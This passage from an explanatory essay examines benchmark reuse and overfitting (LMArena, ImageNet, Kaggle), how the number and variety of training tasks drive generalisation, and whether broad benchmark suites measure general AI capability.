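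In its first reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and leave the other results unpublished. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

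Private tests also supply companies with users' prompts, which they can use for test-task training. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, up from 23.5% without that data, but gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

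### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on two public tests, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had inflated the scores. They made new versions of both tests, following the original procedures as closely as they could, with images from the same sources and the same instructions for the labellers. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

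Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new tests, and L_D and L_D′ are the true error rates on the distributions they were drawn from. The gap between L_S and L_D is the effect of adapting to the old test, the gap between L_D and L_D′ is any real difference in difficulty, and the gap between L_D′ and L_S′ is sampling error on the new test. With 10,000 images, this sampling error is about one percentage point at most, far too small to explain the drop in accuracy.

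To separate the other two parts, the researchers compared older and newer models. The newer models tended to lose slightly less accuracy. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the model with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either test.

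Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest images they had collected, the models recovered almost exactly their original ImageNet scores. The comparison can't rule out score inflation that affected old and new models equally, because that would look the same as a harder test.

Kaggle competitions avoid this problem. The site randomly divides each test into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner at the end. The two parts should be equally hard, so a model that does better on the public part either did so by chance or was adapted to it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

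Two contests with heavily reused test sets showed little sign of adaptation. In a speech-recognition contest, people made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public items. With more submissions (k) than items (n), the √(k/n) attack could greatly inflate scores, and even the bound for models fixed in advance allows errors of up to 4.7 points. Yet the top 10% of submissions scored about one point higher on the private part of the test set than on the public part. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, the top entries' public scores were about one point too high.

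The researchers found more small gaps than chance should produce, especially among the top entries. They can't tell how many came from adaptation, because they assumed that submissions were independent when many contestants had probably used similar models.

Only five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had large gaps, and all five had very small tests or flawed splits. One had a public test of just 90 items. Another had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people, so its effective size was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive reuse, but caution that a reliable recommendation would need broader study. Their figure is far below the 500,000 needed to withstand a thousand random guesses, because real contestants don't behave like the attacker.

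### Why repeated use did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary researchers behave as if they were using the Ladder. If they use a test only to see whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore the small differences that an attacker would exploit. Researchers also base their ideas mostly on knowledge of the problem, which makes those ideas more likely than random changes to bring a real gain.

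Similar models make similar mistakes, so picking the best of them inflates the score less. If the scores of the 27 equally good models had a correlation of 0.75, the best score's unearned gain on 500 items would fall from 4.5 points to about 2.2. In a simulation on the blog levon003, the blogger trained 24 versions of one type of model on the same 400 examples and kept the best score on 100 test items. Over 600 repetitions, that score was too high by an average of 1.5 points. With equally good models and independent errors, it would have been too high by more than five points. The versions probably shared many of their errors, although differences in their true accuracy would also reduce the gain.

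Another possible reason, according to research cited by Roelofs and colleagues, is that many tests offer more than two answers per question. A wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the right answer, but a wrong guess on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, leaves 999 possibilities, so a score reveals less about the correct labels.

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, a later essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt, who also worked on the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He argues that they drove so much progress, even though researchers broke the statistical rules for using them, because they were good at ranking models, while the scores themselves changed from one dataset to the next. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that is as large as ImageNet but deliberately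 unlike it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

These reassuring results come from models that received only scores from the test. ImageNet had a separate set of training images, and Kaggle kept the answers hidden. A developer who checks only whether each new score beats the last learns at most one bit per attempt, or 1,000 bits from 1,000 attempts. The answer key to 10,000 four-option questions contains 20,000 bits, and a language model that trains on a web page containing the key can learn all of it at once.

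Hardt thinks that training on the web also threatens the rankings, because it prepares some models for the test better than others. ImageNot avoided this by training every design from scratch on the same data, which would be far too expensive for today's largest models. He recommends giving every model the same task-specific training before testing it, an approach he and his colleagues tried on MMLU and GSM8K.

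## Does training on enough different tasks make a model generalise?

Developers who use a suite only for its scores give their models little information about the answers. If they instead trained on every item, high scores on those items would show very little, but the training might still make the model better at other work. One reason is that a large suite contains many different tasks, and one general rule may be easier to learn than a separate answer to each.

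A model trained on ten instructions of the form "replace this piece of text with that one" can learn a separate habit for each. With ten thousand instructions, it would need ten thousand habits, and each would help with only one training example in ten thousand. A general procedure, which finds the first piece of text and puts the second in its place, helps with every example, so training on any of them improves it. Adding different instructions therefore makes the separate habits slower to learn without slowing the general procedure. Adding more examples of the same ten instructions only reinforces the ten habits.

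### How many tasks it takes

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) tested this idea on almost the same problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each prompt contained a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model had to apply the rule at the first place where it fitted. The researchers trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on a million examples each, varying the number of different rules in those examples. They then tested each model on 100,000 examples with rules it had not seen in training.

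Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, despite having more than 3,300 examples of each. Performance changed sharply at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalised, even when there were so many rules that each appeared only a handful of times.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a harder version of the task. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. Training on more instructions again helped the model follow unfamiliar ones. With 9,000 instructions, halving the number of examples did not hurt performance as long as the researchers cut examples evenly across the instructions.

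In 40% of these items, the word to replace did not occur in the sentence, so the correct answer was the unchanged sentence. Models trained on too few instructions got only the items in that 40% right. They could score up to 40% without being able to do the replacement and encryption at all, so an overall score would have made them look partly skilled.

The prompts in these experiments stated the rule. In other experiments, the model has to work out the task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of such tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task they shuffled the pixels differently and reassigned the labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The model saw up to 100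 labelled images, one at a time, and had to predict each label before seeing it.

With few training tasks, the model memorised them all and didn't improve as it saw more examples in the prompt. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which of its training tasks it was facing. It could also learn from the examples of an unfamiliar task, but only after training on a large number of tasks, at least 8,192 in the main experiment. In a closer study of a smaller model, Kirsch and colleagues repeated the training 32 times for each number of tasks. Almost every run ended in either memorising or generalising. Some runs began to generalise at 6,000 tasks, and above the range where results were mixed, every run did.

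Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing eight random numbers, x, with a result

y = w·x + noise,

and the model has to predict the result for new numbers. During training, the researchers drew every prompt from a fixed set of M tasks. The model can then follow either of two strategies:

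- Memorising: store all M lists of weights, check how well each fits the examples in the prompt, and average the lists. If list i has a total squared error of Eᵢ on the examples, it gets a share proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise.
- Generalising: calculate the weights from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method for noisy data. The estimate is (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs, y the results, and I is the identity matrix.

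Memorising the training tasks gives the lowest possible error on those tasks, while ridge regression gives the lowest possible error on new ones. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model's predictions closely matched those of the memorising strategy. As the number of tasks increased further, its predictions gradually approached those of ridge regression.

The researchers found that the effect of adding examples per task depended on the number of tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks (2¹⁴), extra examples moved the model towards memorising and made it worse at new tasks, but with 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, they moved it towards ridge regression and made it better at new tasks. For a smaller model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding more data to a narrow suite could therefore make a model worse at tasks outside it.

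These results also give some hope that a finite suite can be enough. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of weights from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, to about 33,000 and 66,000 tasks. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the model can't have relied on having seen a similar task for every possible one.

Results from video games are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on as many as they like and test it on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, meaning they did much better on those levels than on new ones. Some of the gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

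### Limited storage or a race between two solutions

Researchers disagree about why a model stops memorising when it has enough tasks. It may run out of capacity, since every memorised task takes up some of it, whereas a rule takes up the same amount however many tasks it covers. This fits the finding by Raventós and colleagues that making a small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, because a larger model could store more tasks. If this were the only reason, training on a broad suite would do little to make a large language model generalise, because such a model can store any practical suite.

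*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) describes a model that switched from memorising to generalising even though it had room to memorise more items. The training data contained K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random label of plus or minus. Each prompt showed 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The model could answer by remembering the label from training or by finding the item earlier in the prompt and copying its label. Copying also works for new items. The model switched from remembering to copying when K was about 10,000, although the part of the network that remembers labels could learn as many as 50,000 when trained alone.

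They explain the switch as a race. Training makes large changes only while the model is still making errors. If the remembering part learns the labels first, few errors are left from which the copying part could learn. If the copying part gets there first, remembering slows down instead. Learning to copy takes a time proportional to the number of items in the prompt, N, and doesn't depend on K. The time needed to memorise K labels grows like K^0.7. The two times are equal when

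K ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43.

Doubling the prompt length should therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The exponent measured in experiments was 1.41. This close match is good evidence that the race explains what happened in this one-layer model, though Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out that limited capacity matters in other models. If the same thing happens in large language models, they could learn general rules even from a suite that they have ample capacity to memorise.

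*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) shows both mechanisms in a single model. The tasks are Markov chains, which move at random among ten states, with the probability of each move depending only on the current state. A model can memorise the chains it trains on, identify which one it is seeing, and recall its probabilities. Or it can count how often each state has followed the current one so far, which works for any chain.

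With fewer than about 94 chains, the model went straight to memorising. The researchers then changed how quickly the model learned each of the two solutions. Slowing the part that learns to count roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the memorising part the identity of each chain raised it about tenfold. Slowing the counting part didn't change the network's size or structure, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the threshold moved. Gibson and colleagues also found a capacity limit, but at about 7,000 chains. They think the model can't memorise more chains than that, however long it trains.

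### Generalisation that fades with more training

When trained on between 94 and 7,000 chains, the model learned to generalise and later went back to memorising. The time before it went back grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of training chains, so a model trained on 6,300 chains would take about 25 times as long as one trained on 3,500. As the model returned to memorising, its error on new chains rose but its error on the training chains kept falling, so a developer who watched only the scores on the training suite would have seen steady improvement.

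Gibson and colleagues measured what fraction of the chains each model had memorised. The results suggest that a model with too many chains to hold could not reliably store and recall any of them, rather than memorising as many as it could and applying the general method to the rest. The fraction memorised also suggested a limit of around 7,000 chains. This figure is an extrapolation, because the models' error was still falling slowly when training ended and a longer run might have revealed more memorising.

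*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) questions whether training on enough tasks can stop a model from returning to memorising. In one experiment, a model sees a series of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. It can memorise the contents of the urns in its training data or count the balls it has seen. Even with a very large number of urns, the model's predictions moved slowly towards the memorising strategy as training went on. By contrast, Raventós and colleagues had reported that above the threshold, more training only moved a model towards the general method.

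The explanation that Wurgaft and colleagues offer is a trade-off between simplicity and fit. After t steps of training, the model's preference for memorising over generalising is approximately

γt^(1−α)ΔL − C.

ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training tasks, C is how much more complex it is, and γ and α are constants that the researchers estimate from the model's behaviour. At the start t is small, so the model mostly uses the simpler, general method. As training continues, the first term grows until it exceeds C, and the model shifts towards memorising. Adding tasks delays this shift because it raises C and lowers ΔL. With only three fitted constants, the theory predicted the models' behaviour very accurately in three different kinds of problem.

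The slow movement towards memorising appeared with urns, while the earlier claim concerned regression, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Raventós and colleagues also trained some small models for four times as long and found the same threshold. But a movement that takes many times longer than the experiment would be hard to detect, so the threshold may mark the number of tasks at which memorising takes longer than anyone is willing to train. With enough tasks, the delay could become practically infinite, because ΔL shrinks towards zero as the memorised tasks cover nearly all the possibilities.

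If a model trained on a fixed suite still generalises when training stops, it matters little to the developer whether it would have kept generalising with more training. The developer can check this only by testing the model on tasks left out of training, and has to do so at the end, because a model that generalised earlier may no longer do so.

### New tasks of the same kind

In nearly all of these experiments, the "new" tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The regression models were tested with new lists of weights, but never with a curve in place of a straight line. The CoinRun agents were tested on new levels of CoinRun. A threshold measured this way shows when a model can handle more tasks of a kind it was trained on.

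To test what happens outside that range, Zhang and colleagues trained models on many rules of one restricted form, for example with every letter repeated several times, as in "aaabbbccc". These models could apply unfamiliar rules of the same form. On rules with less repetition or none, their accuracy was zero, however many restricted rules they had learned.

Combining different forms of rule helped. The researchers used three: repeated letters, repeated patterns such as "abcabc", and mirrored patterns such as "abccba". Models trained on the first two together had zero accuracy on less restricted rules. When the researchers added the third, models began to apply rules with no restriction, provided that they had trained on more than 500 rules. So a thousand tasks that share one peculiarity may be less useful than a thousand tasks of several kinds. It is also hard to tell in advance how many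 kinds are enough, because the second form of rule seemed to add nothing until the third was included.

Kirsch and colleagues found broader transfer in a model trained on scrambled digits, which could learn to classify other images from 99 examples in its prompt. It reached 62% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 53% on Japanese characters, where guessing would score about 10%. A model trained from scratch in the ordinary way on the same 99 examples reached 51% and 38%. The model trained on digits had evidently learned a method of learning that wasn't specific to them. However, the new problems had the same form as the old ones, with ten categories of image and a label for each example, and accuracy on colour photographs was only 19%.

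### Agents trained with many harnesses

Language-model agents offer a more realistic test, since developers can vary the conditions in which an agent works. Earlier experiments showed that training in one environment often does little to improve performance in others. Xi and colleagues got good results in five environments by training in all of them, but this doesn't show how well the agent would do in an environment it wasn't trained in.

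In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the agent program, which they call the harness. They divided it into five parts: the initial instructions, the tools, how results appear, how long histories are handled, and the order of work. They wrote three versions of each part, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts occurred together exactly twice.

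They used reinforcement learning on about 13,500 tasks to train two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained each model with a single harness. They tested the agents on different tasks, both in 18 unfamiliar combinations and in Claude Code, a commercial Anthropic harness not used in training. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the smaller model completed after training with one of the two algorithms.

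| Benchmark and harness | Before training | Trained with 1 harness | Trained with 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | 18.1 | 37.3 | 52.8 |
| ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | 33.9 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| PinchBench, Claude Code | 32.7 | 41.0 | 51.5 |
| JobBench-Easy, Claude Code | 6.8 | 5.8 | 14.8 |

ClawGym-Bench is the benchmark most like the training tasks. On the professional tasks of JobBench-Easy, training with one harness didn't improve the agent's score when it moved to Claude Code, while training with 18 more than doubled it. Across both models, both algorithms and all three benchmarks, agents trained with 18 harnesses beat those trained with one in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.1 and 15.5 points. On the harness used for single-harness training, the larger model scored almost the same either way, with 59.6% after training with 18 harnesses and 59.8% after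 training with that harness alone.

With the same amount of training, agents that used all 243 harnesses did worse than those that used the chosen 18, even though the 243 included the ones in the test. They had less practice with each harness, so a longer run might have reversed this result. The choice of harnesses also mattered. On ClawGym-Bench, agents trained on 18 harnesses picked at random scored 47.9% in new combinations, while agents trained on just three, chosen to include every version of every part, scored 48.8%.

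This is good evidence that varied training makes an agent less dependent on one program, a weakness Shibaev and colleagues found in models trained for SWE-bench. It is weaker evidence that varied training helps with unfamiliar tasks, because Bai and colleagues varied how the agent worked but kept the training tasks the same.

### A million items out of 3.5 billion

The harness experiment covered 18 of 243 combinations, or about 7%. Real work varies in many more ways. Suppose 20 features describe a task, such as its length, the programming language, and how clear the instructions are, and each feature has three possible values. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A suite of a million items, each with a different combination, would cover about 0.03% of them.

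Whether that is enough depends on how the features combine to determine the right answer. If each feature has its own separate effect, the model has only 60 effects to learn, and each would appear in about 333,000 of a million evenly spread items. If the effect of one feature depends on another, the model has to learn about pairs of values, and so on for larger combinations.

| The answer depends on | Patterns to learn | Average number of items showing each |
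|---|---|---|
| Single features | 60 | 333,000 |
| Pairs of features | 1,710 | 111,000 |
| Groups of three | 30,780 | 37,000 |
| All 20 together | 3.5 billion | 0.0003 |

In the last row, every combination has an answer unrelated to the others, so no rule exists and a model trained on a million items learns nothing about the remaining 99.97%. In the other rows, a tiny fraction of the combinations contains all the information the model needs. Low coverage alone is therefore no reason to expect a model trained on a large suite to fail elsewhere. A large number of items does not guarantee success either, even where a rule exists, because the model may learn a shortcut that works only for the items in the suite.

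Assuming an even spread is also optimistic. If every long task in a suite comes with clear instructions, the model never practises a long task with vague ones, however many items the suite contains. Zhang and colleagues studied a milder form of this problem by making some replacement rules common and most of them rare. With 1,000 rules, a very uneven mixture sharply reduced accuracy on new rules. With 10,000 or 100,000, it did little harm because even the rare rules together provided enough variety.

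Developers cannot use these experiments to determine how many tasks a real suite needs. The thresholds range from 94 Markov chains to more than 16,000 regression problems, although all the models were small transformers. They also change with the difficulty of the problem, the length of the prompt and the training settings. Increasing model size can help or hinder generalisation. Kirsch and colleagues saw generalisation only in models that were large enough, while Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider models memorised more.

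A real suite doesn't have an obvious number of tasks. MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, might count as one task (answering multiple-choice questions), as 57 (its subjects), or as thousands (its separate questions). A language model has also learned many relevant rules before training on the suite, so it might need far fewer tasks than a model that starts from nothing. Developers can get a more useful answer by leaving whole kinds of task out of training and testing whether performance on those improves as they add other kinds.

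## Does a broad suite measure general ability, and would it still do so as a target?

Outsiders can compare the scores of many models on many benchmarks, though they can't remove a kind of task from a leading model's training to see what happens. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. People who think high scores across a broad suite show general ability can cite this pattern as evidence, but it can also have other causes, and it might not last once developers train for the whole suite.

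### Putting forty benchmarks on one scale

A simple average of scores is misleading when models have taken different tests, because a model that took only easy ones would come out ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that avoids this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and allows for the difficulty of each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

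score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A program adjusts all these numbers until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the language benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The original GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 3, it would predict 20% and 41%. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about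 a fifth of the possible combinations.

A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks a model can complete. The typical single benchmark explained 62%. The exceptions suggest some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

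The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Principal component analysis summarises scores without assuming a curve. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the index. The first component, the general capability factor, captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it does well on nearly every benchmark.

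The second component was much smaller, and only just larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and completing long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". He filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

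### Models from different years

Epoch AI has also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation depended little on whether the two benchmarks tested the same kind of skill. The median for pairs from the same category, such as coding or mathematics, differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs from different categories.

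Some of this agreement comes from comparing models that are years apart. Among children aged five to fifteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, even if tall ten-year-olds know no more words than short ones. Similarly, a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. Suppose that among models of the same age, two skills are unrelated and scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average levels of both skills rise together over the years, and these averages have a standard deviation of 10 points across the whole sample, the correlation between the two skills in that sample will be 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8.

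Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of model age. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks had positive correlations, averaging 0.71. Steady progress over time therefore explains only part of the factor, at least in this small sample.

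Size may explain more of it, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and larger ones tend to do better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers apply the standard methods of psychology to language models, the dominant factor they find is mostly a stand-in for size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence several abilities, which then influence scores, and allows for measurement error. When Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit better than an existing method that reduces the scores to a few components.

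A factor that reflects model size can still reflect real ability, because larger models may be better at most things. But it is less useful for choosing between the leading models. These are all large and recent, so they differ less in general capability, and their particular strengths and weaknesses matter more.

Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. But the later group contained only four models, so one unusual model could have caused much of the fall, and Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. Uneven preparation may also make the factor look weaker than it is, since benchmark results agreed more closely once Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt had given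 every model the same practice.

### Forty tests with the information of 1.4

If benchmarks largely agree, adding more of them provides less new information than their number suggests. Suppose every pair among n tests has a correlation of ρ, and that all the scores have the same variance. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single score. For unrelated tests it would be 1/n times as large. The suite therefore contains as much independent information as

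n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

unrelated tests. Forty tests with a correlation of 0.73 give 40/29.47, or about 1.4. No number of further tests could raise this above 1/0.73, which is 1.37 before rounding.

This calculation is rough because it applies Epoch AI's median correlation to every pair of tests. If all correlations are equal, the effective number of tests is also 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance. Burnham's figure of about half would give about two tests, still far fewer than forty.

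The table shows the consequences if each test measures one shared ability plus something of its own. The last column assumes that a new test has the same correlation with the rest.

| Number of tests | Effective number | Correlation of the average with the shared ability | Variance on a new test left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 47% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 30% |
| 40 | 1.36 | 0.995 | 28% |
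| 1,000 | 1.37 | 0.9998 | 27% |

Ten tests measure the shared ability well, and forty measure it almost perfectly. If contamination raises a model's score on one of forty benchmarks by 20 points, its average rises by only half a point. But if something common to all forty, such as a shared question format, raises every score by 20 points, the average also rises by 20.

Adding similar tests improves coverage much less. Even a thousand of them would leave 27% of the variance on a new test unexplained, and more if the new test were unlike the others. A model could therefore have an excellent average score and still do poorly at a job that none of the tests resembles.

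### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Choosing tests whose results disagree more would improve coverage but also make the ranking depend more on which tests are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing the tasks in a benchmark can change which method looks best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measured this effect for algorithms that learn continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints. Subsets of 10 to 15 tests, about as many as earlier studies had used, gave a different winner from the full benchmark roughly 20% to 25% of the time. Larger suites gave more stable rankings, but a moderate random search could still find small subsets that favoured different algorithms. People who choose the tests after seeing the results could therefore make their own method look best.

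Disagreement between tasks can even leave no sensible ranking at all. Suppose three tasks rank three models as follows:

- Coding: A, B, C
- Mathematics: B, C, A
- Writing: C, A, B

A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so whichever model comes first, another beats it on most tasks. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some fault of this kind. With three or more candidates, no method can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

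- It always produces a consistent order.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It prevents any one voter from always deciding the result.
- It compares two candidates without being affected by a third.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) says this analysis revealed a trade-off between diversity and stability. Tasks that all rank the models in the same order produce a stable overall ranking, but the extra tasks add little. If the tasks disagree, they show more about the models, but the overall ranking depends more on the choice of tasks and models.

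Gordienko and colleagues used average ranks, a common way of combining results, to compare 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by accuracy, speed and length of answer. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. They found similar reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. This example combined different measures of performance, but average ranks can behave the same way when they combine results from different tasks.

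Averaging the scores themselves avoids this reversal, but gives more weight to benchmarks on which models' scores differ most. The problem is also smaller when one dimension explains most of the results, because models then usually rank in the same order across tasks. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks from their data, 95% of their estimates of yearly progress were between 0.43 and 0.64 capability units, close to the 0.55 they estimated from the full set.

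A developer can also change a ranking by training for some of the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as a form of vote manipulation. Training on each dataset takes a certain amount of resources and can raise the model's score on it by a certain amount. The problem is to determine whether the developer has enough resources to train on a set of datasets that would put the model first. Suppose a model is one point behind the leader on the average of 40 benchmarks, and preparation adds 10 points to each benchmark it targets. The developer would need to prepare for five benchmarks to take the lead, or nine if the suite had 80. A larger suite makes this kind of gaming require more training, but the developer still needs to prepare for only about an eighth of the benchmarks.

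### Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds

That calculation assumes that preparing for one benchmark doesn't help with the others. Burnham describes two possible worlds that differ on this point. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each one.

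AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks. The general capability factor would appear in either world.

Burnham thinks Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at that work but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although developers might spend just as much if practice in one field greatly improved performance in others. Krakauer cites a related argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the model any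 general ability to reason.

Some positions fall between these two. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical pattern, from a general ability that causes the pattern. Psychologists have long debated this distinction for human intelligence. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. If each test used a random 73% of a large number of equally important, independent abilities, the correlation between tests would be about 0.73, even with no general ability causing it. Training one small ability would then help with many tests but not with every task.

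More correlations between existing models won't settle the matter, because they don't show what happens when a developer changes one thing. Shibaev and colleagues' seven coding models improved mainly on SWE-bench, which fits the contingent world better, but the models were fairly small and narrowly trained.

Burnham suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that tests something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. If they did, that would favour the deep account. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would make the models look less general than they are.

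Focusing on models released before the benchmark appeared would help. In the deep world, their scores should follow the general factor from the start. In the contingent world, scores might stay low until the benchmark became popular, then rise faster than the general factor predicts. This evidence would still not be conclusive, because a developer might have trained a model on similar tasks for other reasons.

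In *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), the writer Steve Newman asks whether a model that develops judgement and insight in mathematics or coding would have a head start in messier fields. Burnham also quotes Newman's question about how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", which means training on so many kinds of task that users seldom ask for anything unfamiliar. Burnham sees no limit in principle to this approach. If the world is contingent, though, developers have to spend money, data and computing power on each improvement, and broad progress will continue only as long as they have enough of all three.

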